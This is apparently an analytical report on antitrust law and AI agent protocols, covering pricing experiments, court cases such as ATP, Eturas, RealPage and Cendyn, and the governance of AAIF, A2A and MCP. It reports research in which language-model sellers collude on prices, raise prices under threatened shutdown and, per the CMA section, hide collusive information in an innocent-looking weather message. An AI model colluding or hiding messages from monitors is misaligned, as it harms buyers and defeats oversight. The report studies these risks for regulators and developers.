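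Pressure from the chief executive had a clearer effect. When a message threatened to shut down agents that did not keep healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. Without that threat, a warning that a regulator was reading the messages lowered the average price to $86.24. With both the threat and the warning, the price was $96.16, so the warning made almost no difference when agents were also threatened.

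Other agents have colluded more openly. In one simulation in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three sellers that could message each other agreed in the first round to charge 15 and wrote about working together and avoiding price wars. Fish and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment, by the company Andon Labs, in which language models used the available channels to collude.

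But agents do not always send incriminating messages. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) gave two trading agents a message channel and found almost no threats. None of the messages in four runs contained words such as "punish", "cheat" or "betray". A regulator that looked only for threats would have found little evidence against the agents, even if they were colluding.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an agent cooperation standard. Six language models played four games in which each player gains by letting the others down. In one, two players each name a price from $2 to $5, and each can gain by naming a slightly lower price than the other. The researchers then added mechanisms meant to support cooperation. On a scale from 0% (nobody cooperates) to 100% (everybody does), the models scored as follows.

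| Mechanism | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Records of how a player treated others | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that chooses for players who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts that make payments depend on what players do | 80% |

Repeated play, mediators and contracts all scored at least 99% when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned most. The researchers present this as good news, and for most joint projects it is, but in the price game a perfect score means that nobody undercuts anyone else's price.

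Contracts work just as well for the two sellers in the worked example. Suppose their contract requires a seller that undercuts the other to pay the other $250. Undercutting then earns $150 instead of $400. If B charges $8 anyway, A earns $250 in compensation by staying at $10, but only $200 by matching B's price. Each seller now does best by charging $10, whatever the other does. The promise rule in the six-rule example would help enforce this contract.

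### How much weight the experiments can bear

All of these markets are much simpler than real ones, and most have a single product, steady costs and the same few sellers throughout. When Calvano and colleagues let one seller enter and leave at random, the profit gain fell below 60%. With five language models, Keppo and colleagues found almost no collusion.

Results also depend heavily on the set-up. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports near-monopoly prices in some configurations and competitive prices in others. Prices were lower where agents saw rivals' prices and a summary of past prices, which may have made coordination harder. Keppo and colleagues found that prices fell when one agent had less access to past prices than the other. It is too early to say whether showing agents more or less price data would keep prices down.

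Prompts can reduce collusion, but not reliably. Keppo and colleagues found that agents responded to explicit instructions to avoid collusion. Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer early profits to later ones, which in theory should weaken collusion, but the average price fell only from 1.689 to 1.685.

Keppo and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing raised margins only when all local competitors had adopted it. This fits their own finding that similar sellers collude more easily.

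These objections are good reasons to doubt that agents will collude widely without help. They are much less reassuring about the pricing rule, which supplies what the agents in the experiments often lacked. Five certified agents don't have to discover a common strategy or guess how the others will respond, as five independent agents would, because the standard specifies both.

### What makes the pricing rule dangerous

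Suppose A's agent asks $10, and each agent has time to answer the other's offer before the buyers choose. If B's agent matches the $10, the pricing rule stops both from going lower, and each seller earns $300. If B's agent asks $8 instead, A's agent matches that, and each earns $200, so B does better by matching the $10. Without the rule, matching would not keep the price at $10, because either agent could still drop to $8 at the last moment and take all the buyers.

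Under the rule, a seller can still ask $8 if it makes its first offer at the last moment. But agents that answer within seconds will usually have time to match, and buyers then lose their chance of a discount.

The danger comes from three features together. The rule governs price, so people outside the agreement pay for the cooperation. It applies to sellers that compete for the same buyers. And because the certificate shows that both agents follow the rule, each can rely on the other's restraint.

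The certification rule makes this worse because it can block the usual remedy for high prices, a new seller that charges less. If a third seller entered the worked market and charged $8, it would normally win all 100 buyers, and the other two would have to cut their prices. But if the buyers' agents ignore uncertified sellers, as they ignored the startup's $55 bike, the new seller sells nothing and the price stays at $10.

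The developers' best defence of the pricing rule is that rapid undercutting could push sellers into offering prices they cannot honour. Each seller can prevent this without any promise from its competitors by setting a minimum price for its own agent. A seller with a cost of $4 might tell its agent never to go below $5.

### Whether a narrower standard would be safe

The obvious remedy is to limit the standard to matters such as identity, message formats and traffic on shared services. This would remove the pricing rule, which is the most direct route to higher prices, but some risks would remain.

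The promise rule should let a buyer's agent and a seller's agent make binding commitments about the deal between them, but the standard should not support commitments between competitors on prices, output or customers. If two competing sellers' agents could make binding commitments about what they charge everyone else, they could write the $250 contract themselves.

A rule can also raise prices without mentioning them. The booking-site rule is harmless when it limits how many requests agents send. But if the agents sell appointments with bike mechanics, a similar rule limiting how many each may offer per day makes appointments scarce and raises their price, even though it looks like traffic management. The developers should ask whether each rule benefits the agents by reducing waste or by leaving customers with fewer or more expensive choices.

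Developers should also be careful about what agents reveal. A buyer needs to know whom an agent acts for and whether it keeps its promises, but a competing seller doesn't need to know the agent's pricing instructions or how it will respond to a discount. Each developer should write its own pricing prompts and let users choose their own goals, since Keppo and colleagues found that differences in goals make collusion harder.

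Even a narrow standard can't guarantee competitive prices, because the agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments reached high prices without any shared rule. Whether such pricing would be illegal is a separate question, but the developers can test whether their standard makes it more likely. Before adopting the standard, they could run the same simulated market with and without it, using several prompts and different numbers of sellers. If prices are higher with the standard, they should find the rule responsible and change it, even if it isn't about price.

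## Shared pricing systems in court: airline fares, Eturas and RealPage

The agents in the pricing experiments often kept prices high without promising each other anything. American law usually lets sellers do this, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. When competing sellers use the same pricing system, a court has to decide whether they merely bought the same tool or agreed with each other through it. Airlines, travel agencies, landlords and hotels have faced that question, with different results.

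### Airline fares as messages

By the late 1980s almost every U.S. airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the major airlines jointly owned. ATP passed the fares to travel agents' reservation systems and to the other airlines. In 1992 the Justice Department sued ATP and eight airlines for using the database to negotiate prices. The Justice Department's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) identifies three data fields that mattered most.

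| Field | Official purpose | Alleged use |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket date | The day a fare goes on sale | Propose an increase and see who follows |
| Last ticket date | The day a fare ends | Propose ending a discount |
| Footnote designator | A code, such as "A" or "32", that points to a note with these dates | Link fares on different routes into one offer |

Suppose an airline wanted to raise a $300 fare to $340. It could file the higher fare with a first ticket date two weeks away and keep selling at $300 until then, so it lost no customers by proposing the increase. If its competitors filed the same increase with the same date, they all raised their fares together. If one did not, the airline could postpone the date and try again.

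The airlines could also punish a rival for discounting. In April 1989 American Airlines offered low fares on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta offered them on all its flights on that route. American matched Delta but gave its fares a last ticket date only a few days away. It then filed the same low fares, with the same date and footnote code, between Dallas and Atlanta, which were both Delta hubs. Delta cut its Chicago discount back to two flights, and American withdrew the Atlanta fares. Many travellers then paid up to $138 more for a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago.

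The department counted more than 50 such agreements and called them price fixing, which is illegal per se. It also claimed, under the rule of reason, that the airlines had jointly designed a database that made coordination easier than it needed to be, even when they reached no specific agreement. The ticket dates were of little use to customers because they were wrong 54% of the time, and travel agents' screens did not show the footnote codes.

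The airlines settled without a trial or admitting wrongdoing. United and USAir agreed to a decree in 1992, and the other six airlines and ATP accepted a very similar one in 1994. It banned first ticket dates for ten years and allowed last ticket dates mainly for sales advertised to the public. It also banned codes that linked fares, and fares that an airline filed only to send a message. ATP could not show the airlines a fare change before sending it to the reservation systems. The airlines could still look up each other's current fares and respond to them.

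The second claim points to a risk in writing message formats. The format rule in the six-rule example could accidentally recreate the first ticket date. If a seller's agent can post an offer that opens a week later, and competing sellers' agents can read it and post their own, the sellers have a week to settle on a price before any buyer can accept. The developers could avoid this by letting agents broadcast only offers that a buyer can accept immediately.

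### When silence counted as consent

In Lithuania, competing travel agencies sold package holidays on their own websites through a shared booking system called E-TURAS. On 25 August 2009, the director of Eturas, the company that ran the system, emailed at least one agency to ask for a vote on reducing the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, at 12:20, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a notice through the system's internal mail that any discount above 3% would be cut to 3% from 14:00. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

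The Lithuanian competition authority found that 30 agencies and Eturas had taken part in an illegal practice, and fined all of them except one agency that had reported the matter. Several agencies said they had never read the notice, and a Lithuanian court asked the EU Court of Justice what the authority had to prove. Under the 2016 judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, each agency's liability depends on what it knew.

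- Sending the notice does not by itself prove that an agency knew of it. With other evidence it may support that conclusion, but the agency must have a realistic chance to show that it never opened the message.
- If an agency did know and raised no objection, a court may presume that it joined a concerted practice with the others.
- The agency can rebut this by showing that it publicly distanced itself, reported the cap to the authorities or regularly gave discounts above 3%.
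- If an agency did not know, the automatic cap is not enough to make it liable without other evidence that it consented.

Silence mattered because an agency that read the notice could expect the others on the system to stop at 3% as well, and no longer had to fear a rival's 5% discount. Some agencies said they had stayed only because there was no other system and building their own would have cost too much. The judgment gives them an easier option, since a clear objection to the administrator can be enough to avoid liability. An agency could not have written to all its competitors, because it had no way of knowing who else had received the notice.

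### RealPage and the pooled rents

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. In August 2024 the Justice Department and several states sued it, and later added six property managers as defendants. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes two kinds of illegal agreement that landlords made, one to share confidential data with competitors through the software and the other to use software they knew would align their prices.

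The data included signed leases, renewal offers, applications and forecasts of how many flats would be empty. Suppose a landlord advertises a flat at $2,000 but accepts $1,900. A competitor who relies on public listings sees only the $2,000 and has to guess how low the landlord will go. RealPage's software could use the $1,900 to recommend a rent to the competitor.

By contrast, RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argued that using real rents had led to lower rents, because real rents are typically lower than advertised ones (Fortune, 2025). That could well be true of a single recommendation. But an unadvertised discount wins more tenants when competitors cannot see it, so a landlord who expects competitors' software to detect the discount has less reason to offer it.

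The department also objected to features that had little to do with accurate forecasting. The software would not recommend a rent below a floor based on competitors' rents, but it could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling. Landlords also discussed pricing strategies at user meetings that RealPage organised.

RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains these main terms:

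- When the software recommends a rent, it may use the landlord's own data and public data but, with narrow exceptions, no confidential data from other owners.
- When RealPage trains the models behind the software, it may use other owners' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and come from leases that have ended.
- Its existing models may not use such data to identify differences between areas smaller than a state, and new models may not identify any regional differences.
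- Landlords must be free to reject any recommendation, and each must set its own limits for accepting recommendations automatically.
- The software must let recommendations fall below the market range as far as they can rise above it.
- RealPage may not host discussions between landlords about pricing strategies.

A monitor will check compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, although the department can end it after four. The court approved the deal in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

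Landlords have settled too. Courthouse News reported that the judge had approved a federal settlement with Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 rental units. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reported that LivCor, another landlord, settled with nine states for $7 million. The property manager Willow Bridge agreed to terms in July 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), Willow Bridge may not pool data from different owners, even when all of them are its clients, or agree with a competitor to use a particular pricing product.

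Renters brought their own class action, and a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right, according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

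Some government cases continue. A group of states has argued that the federal deal does not end their claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A judge has cancelled the March 2027 date for the District of Columbia's jury trial, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. RealPage's settlement is therefore a better guide to what the Justice Department objects to than to what a court would hold.

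### Why the Las Vegas hotels won

Hotel guests in Las Vegas sued several casino hotels that used the same pricing software, made by Cendyn. The guests lost in August 2025 in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. The opinion, *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (available on FindLaw), was the first from a federal appeals court on this kind of software.

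The guests first claimed that the hotels had agreed with each other to use the software and follow its prices. The hotels had signed up one by one over about a decade, starting with Caesars in 2004. The trial judge found too few facts to support the claim. On appeal, the guests dropped it and argued only that Cendyn's separate licences with each hotel together raised prices.

The court held that competitors do not restrain competition by buying advice from the same firm. It compared Cendyn to a market researcher who tells several hotels that gamblers like to sleep late. The hotels might all start charging for a late check-out, but each would still want to win the others' guests. The licences required the hotels to pay for the software but left them free to set their own prices. The guests alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations, but this did not change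 the result, since hotels may accept advice simply because they trust it.

The ruling is narrow. The judges wrote that competing hotels would "undoubtedly" break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow the software's prices. They added that their analysis might change if Cendyn had shared one hotel's confidential information with the others, which the guests did not allege. They also left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives a third party the power to set its prices.

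The advocacy group American Antitrust Institute (2025) urged the full court to rehear the case. The federal agencies had taken a stricter view than the Ninth Circuit. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025), they argued that competitors can break the law by using a common algorithm to set starting prices, even if their final prices differ. They also argued that an invitation to act together, followed by conduct that accepts it, can be enough without direct contact between competitors. Signing up with the same software company could count as acceptance.

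### Four facts that decide these cases

The four systems differ in what their users knew, what data they shared and how much they left to the software.

| | ATP | Eturas | RealPage | Cendyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did users know that competitors were taking part? | Yes | Yes, if they read the notice | Yes, allegedly | Possibly |
| Did they share confidential data or plans? | Planned fares | The coming discount cap | Leases, renewals and forecasts | No |
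| Did the system set prices? | No | It cut discounts automatically | It could, if the landlord allowed it | It could, if the hotel allowed it |
| Could users depart from the result? | Yes | Yes, with extra steps | Yes | Yes, with permission |

Users could depart from the result in all four systems, so that freedom is a weak defence on its own. The Ninth Circuit made the same point with a 1960 case about a car dealers' association. The association was guilty because its members, who were competitors, had agreed to use a price list as a starting point, even though no dealer had to follow it. A user's conduct counts for more. For example, an Eturas agency that regularly gave 5% discounts had good evidence that it never joined the cap.

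Knowledge matters more in Europe than in the United States. In *Eturas*, knowing about the notice and staying silent were enough for a presumption of participation. In *Gibson*, the court held that hotels would not break the law by choosing the same software without an agreement among themselves, even if each knew that its competitors used it. The facts also differed, because the Eturas notice described a limit on everyone's discounts, while a software licence shows only that a hotel bought the software.

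Shared confidential data is the clearest difference between RealPage and Cendyn. A developer whose agents work for competing sellers should take care with such data, because it can become a hub without joining any standard. If 500 bike shops use its agent, the developer can see the lowest price each shop will accept. The developer should keep one shop's instructions out of the agent that bargains for another. It should also be careful about training a new model on recent negotiations, since RealPage's settlement restricts training as well as live use.

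Delegation is the least settled of the four. A hotel manager can review and reject a recommended price, but an agent that bargains within seconds usually sets the price itself. The Ninth Circuit relied heavily on each hotel's freedom to use its own judgment. That reasoning is weaker when the seller never sees the price, though it still applies reasonably well if each seller chooses its own goals and minimum price.

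### The CMA's warning and two state laws

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority discussed AI agents directly in a March 2026 blog post, *AI and collusion*. It said their current use may be modest but warned that agents setting prices on their own could learn to coordinate without being told to. It also cited an experiment in which agents hid information in an innocent-looking message about the weather. A company that only reads its agents' messages could miss that kind of collusion.

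The authority's advice is stricter than *Gibson* on shared software. A business may break UK law if it can reasonably expect that a pricing recommendation draws on a competitor's confidential information, even if nobody has told it that. A company that supplies pricing advice to competing firms can also be liable. The authority advises firms that use language models to set prices to consider testing how the models respond to different prompts and adding explicit instructions against collusion.

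UK leniency now covers firms that confess to sharing sensitive information through a common algorithm, and informants can receive up to £250,000. The CMA can investigate a whole market and order changes without proving any agreement, so it may be able to act when agents tacitly keep prices high.

Some US states have gone further than the federal courts. In October 2025 California amended its main antitrust statute to cover "common pricing algorithms", meaning methods that two or more people use and that rely on competitors' data to influence a price or other commercial term. The amendment prohibits using such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing someone to adopt the price the algorithm recommends. It also makes it easier for a plaintiff to get past the first stage of a lawsuit. New York passed a narrower law the same month, aimed at landlords who set rents with software that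 combines data from several owners.

California's definition covers both public and confidential data. Agents that follow the pricing rule would probably fall under it, since they read competitors' offers and adjust their own. A court might even see the certification rule as coercive, since it cuts a seller off from certified buyers' agents if the seller's own agent does not comply.

### Testing the record rule

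The developers' pooled record of broken commitments could easily contain more than a buyer needs. Suppose it shows that a bike shop's agent broke 3 of its 400 commitments last month. The failure rate helps a buyer decide whether to trust the agent, but every competing shop can see from the total how many deals the agent made. The record could show only a failure rate of "under 1%" instead.

The developers' engineers might also want to include the agent's instructions, which could show why it backed out. In RealPage's settlement, competitively sensitive information includes a landlord's software settings and pricing strategy as well as its rents. An instruction such as "cancel if someone offers $10 more" is the equivalent for an agent, so the developers should leave it out.

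Using old data lowers the antitrust risk in most information exchanges, but a 12-month delay would make a record of agents' broken promises almost useless to a buyer who wants to know whether an agent broke one last week. RealPage's 12-month limit reflects the usual length of an American lease, and the Justice Department stressed that the right limits depend on the industry. Old data would suit a separate purpose, such as a yearly study of why agents break promises.

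Aggregating and anonymising data also gives less protection than it seems to. RealPage defended its data as aggregated and anonymised, but the settlement generally bars it from showing landlords other owners' confidential data in any form. When there are only a few local competitors, they can often work out whose figures went into an average. Anonymity would also defeat the purpose of the record rule, because the buyer has to know which agent broke its commitment.

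The best protection is to limit who can see the details. An independent body could hold the full records and answer one question at a time from an agent about to make a deal. The developers' staff would have no access to the records, and the body would not tell sellers who had asked about their competitors. The body would also need firm limits on its own role, since Eturas was an intermediary too.

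The record rule is much more dangerous when combined with the pricing rule. If every certified agent has promised not to undercut a matched offer, a discount breaks that promise, and the shared record becomes a list of sellers that cut their prices. Cartels need a way to catch members who cheat, and the airlines allegedly used their fare database to do this. The record should cover only promises that an agent made to the other party in a deal. Each developer should decide on its own how its agents treat an agent with a bad record.

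### Testing the pricing rule

The pricing rule closely resembles an agreement in a 2016 British case that the CMA describes. Two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace, and they used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The CMA calls such conduct "unambiguously illegal". The main difference is that the pricing rule comes from developers who may not sell any bikes, rather than from the sellers themselves.

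The agreement between the developers is easy to prove because a plaintiff can attach the standard to the complaint. The standard lists the parties and the limit on price cuts, and it shows that each developer accepted it expecting the others to do the same. When algorithms reach high prices on their own, a plaintiff has only the prices as evidence, and after *Twombly* an American court will probably dismiss the case.

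The developers could argue that a court should use the rule of reason because they compete in software and have not fixed their own prices. This argument has some force but would probably fail. Sellers choose agents partly for how well the agents compete, so the developers have agreed to remove a feature that could win them customers. They would also struggle to show that the rule is necessary, since each seller can protect itself by setting its own minimum price. In the EU, the rule would very likely be a restriction by object. The Lithuanian authority held Eturas responsible even though it did not compete with the travel agencies.

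The sellers' position is less clear. A shop that picks a certified agent without knowing about the rule has not agreed to anything. A shop that has read the standard knows that other certified sellers will follow the rule, and in the EU it could be liable if it does not object, as were travel agencies that had read the notice and stayed silent. An American shop would cite *Gibson*, but its case would be weaker than the hotels' because accepting the certificate means accepting a limit on its own prices, which the hotels' licences did not impose.

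Making the rule optional would not solve the problem. Sellers were free to depart from both the Eturas cap and the car dealers' price list. An off switch would help a shop that used it often, but the developers would still have agreed on the default. They should remove the rule from the standard.

Each developer could still decide on its own to sell an agent that never undercuts a matched offer. If all three did so without discussing it, an American plaintiff would have little evidence beyond parallel conduct. A developer that did not follow the other two could advertise an agent that finds buyers a lower price.

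## The bodies that write agent protocols today

Real agent protocols come from larger and more open groups than the three developers in the six-rule example. The most important is the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software projects, announced in December 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block each contributed a project (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). By August 2026, AAIF had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon (Axios, *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home*, 2026). Many of these companies compete with each other, so antitrust law applies to the agreements they make through AAIF.

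### What the protocols specify

AAIF hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). MCP, which came from Anthropic, connects an AI application to tools and data, such as a calendar or a shop's stock list. A2A connects agents to each other. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and it moved to AAIF in August 2026.

The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how A2A works. An agent publishes a "card" that lists what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card, sends a task and receives the result. Version 1.0, released in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures that let the agent reading a card check the identity on it.

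In the bike example, the buyer's agent could use A2A to find the two sellers' agents, check their signatures and ask for offers. These features cover most of the format rule, but none of them requires an agent to honour a commitment, avoid uncertified agents or hold its price. The companies that run the agents decide whether they do any of those things.

However, A2A's uses are moving closer to bargaining. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending it to shopping by pairing it with the Agent Payments Protocol. Shoppers' and merchants' agents use A2A for product searches, pricing and order fulfilment, while the payments protocol handles permission to pay. The Agentic AI Foundation has also set up working groups on "identity and trust" and "agentic commerce". If its members ever write a promise rule or a record rule, they will probably start in one of those groups.

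A2A has also had less competition since IBM merged its own agent protocol into it in August 2025. A single standard saves developers work. But under the EU guidelines, competition from other standards is one of the better defences for a body that restricts who takes part, and each merger weakens that defence.

### Who pays and who votes

The Agentic AI Foundation charges Platinum members $350,000, or $370,000 if they don't already belong to the Linux Foundation. Each Platinum member gets a seat on the governing board, but all eight places are taken. Gold members pay at least $200,000 and can nominate candidates for a shared board seat. A company with fewer than 100 employees can join for $10,000 and take part in working groups. Approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join for free but cannot vote.

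A technical committee reviews proposals for new projects and sets the requirements they must meet. It consists of one representative from each of the eight Platinum companies. Anyone may watch its meetings.

The Model Context Protocol and A2A each have their own decision-makers, described in their governance rules. The A2A column shows the arrangements in March 2026, before the move to AAIF.

| | MCP | A2A |
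|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Individual maintainers, subject to a veto by the lead maintainers | Eight companies with one vote each |
| Who picks the decision-makers? | The lead maintainers appoint and remove the core maintainers. | Each company appoints one employee. |
| Who may contribute? | Anyone | Anyone |
| On what licence? | Apache 2.0, a free open-source licence | An open-source licence |

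The eight companies with seats on A2A's committee were Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. They held those seats for a start-up phase. The committee was to choose a permanent arrangement, which would begin 18 months after the project started unless the committee picked another date.

The A2A committee can meet with only four of its eight members and decides by a majority of those present, so under A2A's *Extension and Binding Governance*, three companies could be enough to make an experimental extension official. Such a small vote would matter far more for an extension on how agents respond to competing offers than for one that adds a new file type.

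The startup in the six-rule example could contribute code to A2A and comment on proposals, but eight established companies would make the decision. That falls short of the EU safe harbour, which requires open participation and an objective way of allocating votes. A list of named companies is hard to defend as objective, although it would help that the meetings are public and the arrangement is temporary.

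The Model Context Protocol (MCP) assigns each role to a person rather than a company, so that no single organisation can capture the project. This helps, but the maintainers still have employers, as did the volunteers behind the slanted letter in *Hydrolevel*. For example, the project's *Maintainer update* (2026) announced that a senior engineer at Amazon Web Services had joined the core group.

### What members may not discuss

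The Linux Foundation's *Antitrust Policy*, which its board last amended in 2007, bars members from exchanging information about prices, costs, output, bids and market shares, or discussing an individual company's plans for a product's design or launch date. Meetings must have agendas and accurate minutes. A participant who hears a forbidden discussion must protest, leave if it continues and have the protest recorded. That rule is sensible after *Eturas*, in which silence could count as consent.

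The policy also requires standards to be voluntary. Members may not agree to restrict the use of other standards or try to stop anyone from selling products that don't comply. Working groups must publish their drafts and consider comments from non-members. They may not standardise commercial terms, such as terms of sale. Model Context Protocol's *Antitrust Policy* (2025) repeats the list of forbidden topics and most of the limits on standards.

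These rules closely follow the law and in places go further than it requires. They do not protect a company whose engineers ignore them, because a court will look at what the engineers said and did.

### The computer makers who chose a supplier together

The closest court decision, *Addamax Corporation v. Open Software* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit, 1998), concerns an earlier group of competitors who developed open software together. In the late 1980s AT&T, which had invented the Unix operating system, began restricting Unix licences and working closely with the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Other manufacturers said they feared that AT&T wanted to force a single version of Unix on the market. According to the court, Hewlett-Packard, Digital Equipment and several others formed the nonprofit Open Software Foundation in May 1988 to develop an alternative.

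Their system needed security software, so the foundation invited bids from two small suppliers, Addamax and SecureWare, in November 1989. It chose SecureWare the next month. Addamax's product may have been better, since a witness agreed that the choice was between a Cadillac and a Chevette. Addamax sued in 1991, accusing the computer makers of a boycott and of using their joint buying power to force down the price of security software.

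The trial judge dismissed the per se claims, and Judge Michael Boudin agreed on appeal. He reasoned that a joint venture that makes a real new product is rarely illegal per se, and that deciding which components to buy, from whom and at what price was part of making this product. He added that "flinging around terms" such as cartel and boycott did not change the test. The foundation had registered under a 1984 statute on joint research, but Boudin gave that no weight.

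He also stressed that joint ventures are not automatically legal. Under the rule of reason, Addamax could have argued that the group bought so much of this software that it could push prices below the competitive level. No court decided whether that was true, because the two sides had agreed to try damages first, assuming a violation. Addamax lost because it could not show that the assumed violation had caused its losses. It had entered the market late with an expensive, uncertified product, and customers had begun to leave before the foundation chose SecureWare.

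AAIF is in a similar position when its technical committee accepts one project and rejects another. A rejected developer would probably have to sue under the rule of reason and prove that it lost customers because of the rejection, not because its product was weaker. It would also struggle to complain about a low purchase price, since the founding projects were donated. But *Addamax* is only limited reassurance for AAIF, because the court did not rule that the computer makers' choice was lawful, and the makers remained free to buy Addamax's software for their own products.

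### Whether the founders control the standards

Some critics expect the companies that started these projects to keep control of them. *How to Prevent Open Standards from Getting Captured Again* (2025) quotes a TechCrunch report that one company's version of an open standard could become the default just because it ships fastest or gets the most use. SSRC's *New policy brief from AI Disclosures Project* (2025) announced a study of how MCP might lead to concentration and gatekeeping.

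Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, sees nothing wrong with one version winning. He points to Kubernetes, an open-source program for running software across many computers, as evidence that "dominance emerges from merit and not vendor control". OpenAI likewise said no single company would control the direction of the project it donated. In *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic promised that MCP's governance would stay the same. That may have reassured contributors, but it also left the lead maintainers' veto in place.

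The best answer to the critics is MCP's Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, copy and change the software without paying. A founder therefore can't wait until the industry depends on MCP and then start charging for it. If the maintainers favoured one company, the others could take the existing text and develop their own version. This threat is limited, because a new version is of little use while everyone else's tools run on the old one.

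AAIF's membership of more than 250 is a less convincing safeguard. It makes it hard for any one company to dominate, but antitrust law is just as concerned with control by a group. The eight Platinum companies together pay about $2.8 million and fill every seat on the technical committee. A startup that pays $10,000 can join the discussion but has no seat.

### The Frontier Model Forum and distillation

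In contrast, the Frontier Model Forum lets leading developers share information about safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and its members now also include Amazon and Meta. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the forum to detect distillation, in which a developer copies a model by training another one on its outputs. Each of the three had disclosed information that pointed to large-scale distillation by Chinese developers.

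Developers can detect distillation more easily together. If one developer blocks 500 new accounts for sending similar questions from the same network, it can warn the others to watch for that network. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a think tank's list of useful information, which includes account details, network origins and "hashed" prompts. Hashing turns a prompt into a code, so two companies can check whether they received the same prompt without showing each other the text.

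Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified in 2026 that antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation. He said they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". His testimony is consistent with Bloomberg Law's report, which describes cooperation only on detection.

Countermeasures carry more legal risk than detection. A warning about a suspicious account reveals little about how the developers compete. If they all agree to block the account, they are jointly refusing to deal with a customer, even if they have an excellent reason. They could also make copying harder by agreeing to offer new models only to trusted customers at first. As Just Security points out, a court could see that as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se.

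### Is antitrust law the real obstacle?

Just Security calls fear of antitrust law "a central factor" in the lack of cooperation on AI risks. Besides Meserole's testimony, it cites public calls by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for government action, and off-the-record discussions in which employees blame their companies' lawyers. Similarly, the Justice Department and the FTC found in 2014 that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust.

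The explanation is plausible. An engineer who discovers a new attack may want to call a competitor the same afternoon, but careful legal review takes much longer. The lawyers also have no current federal guidelines to rely on.

But much of this evidence comes from people who want the law changed. The Forum's members would gain from legal protection, and the article was written by people who helped develop a proposal for it. A company can also blame its lawyers to avoid admitting that it would rather not help a competitor. The article concedes that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may play a part.

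Secrecy is another possible reason. A detailed report of an attack could reveal how a developer detects abuse, how much its customers use the model and where its defences failed. A developer might keep that information to itself even without antitrust law.

Antitrust law alone makes it hard to explain which developers cooperate. SpaceX's AI division does not belong to the Forum, although six competitors subject to the same law do. Several of those competitors also work together in AAIF, where each stands to gain commercially if agents and tools are compatible. The comparison between the Forum and AAIF is limited, however, because message formats are about the safest thing competitors can agree on.

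Antitrust law is probably a serious obstacle to joint countermeasures, especially to shared limits on who can use a new model. It is a much weaker explanation for any failure to share basic warnings, since three developers began sharing them without any change in the law. If new guidance or legislation gave the companies clear permission and they still shared little, rivalry and secrecy would be the better explanation.

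### If the protocols moved from formats to conduct

AAIF's protocols carry fairly little antitrust risk because they leave companies free to compete over what their agents do. If AAIF's members wanted to add the six-rule example to A2A, the Linux Foundation's antitrust policy would be an obstacle to most of it.

The format rule would be allowed. The promise rule could probably stay if it only required agents to keep the commitments they had signed, but a standard right to cancel would be a commercial term. The certification rule conflicts with the ban on efforts to keep non-compliant products off the market. The record rule also conflicts with the policy, which is more surprising because the rule looks like a safety measure. The policy forbids members to exchange information about suppliers or customers that might influence how other companies deal with them, and a shared list of agents that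 broke their promises is meant to have that influence. Members could not even discuss the pricing and timing rules at a meeting.

The members could ask the Linux Foundation to change its antitrust policy, which the foundation describes as conservative. An exception for the record rule might be justified if an independent body held the records. But a plaintiff's lawyer would want to show a jury that competitors had relaxed their antitrust policy to allow a rule on pricing.

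The legal analysis would also change. *Addamax* would be less helpful, because the computer makers in that case chose a component for one joint product. A conduct rule would instead restrict the agents that each member sells separately. An American court would ask whether agents need that restriction to work together. In the EU, a compulsory rule on how agents bargain would fall outside the safe harbour, however open the meetings were.

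Voting rights would also matter more. Eight companies choosing a method for signing cards have little opportunity to raise anyone's prices. If the same eight companies decided how agents must respond to a discount, they would be setting terms on which they and their customers compete.

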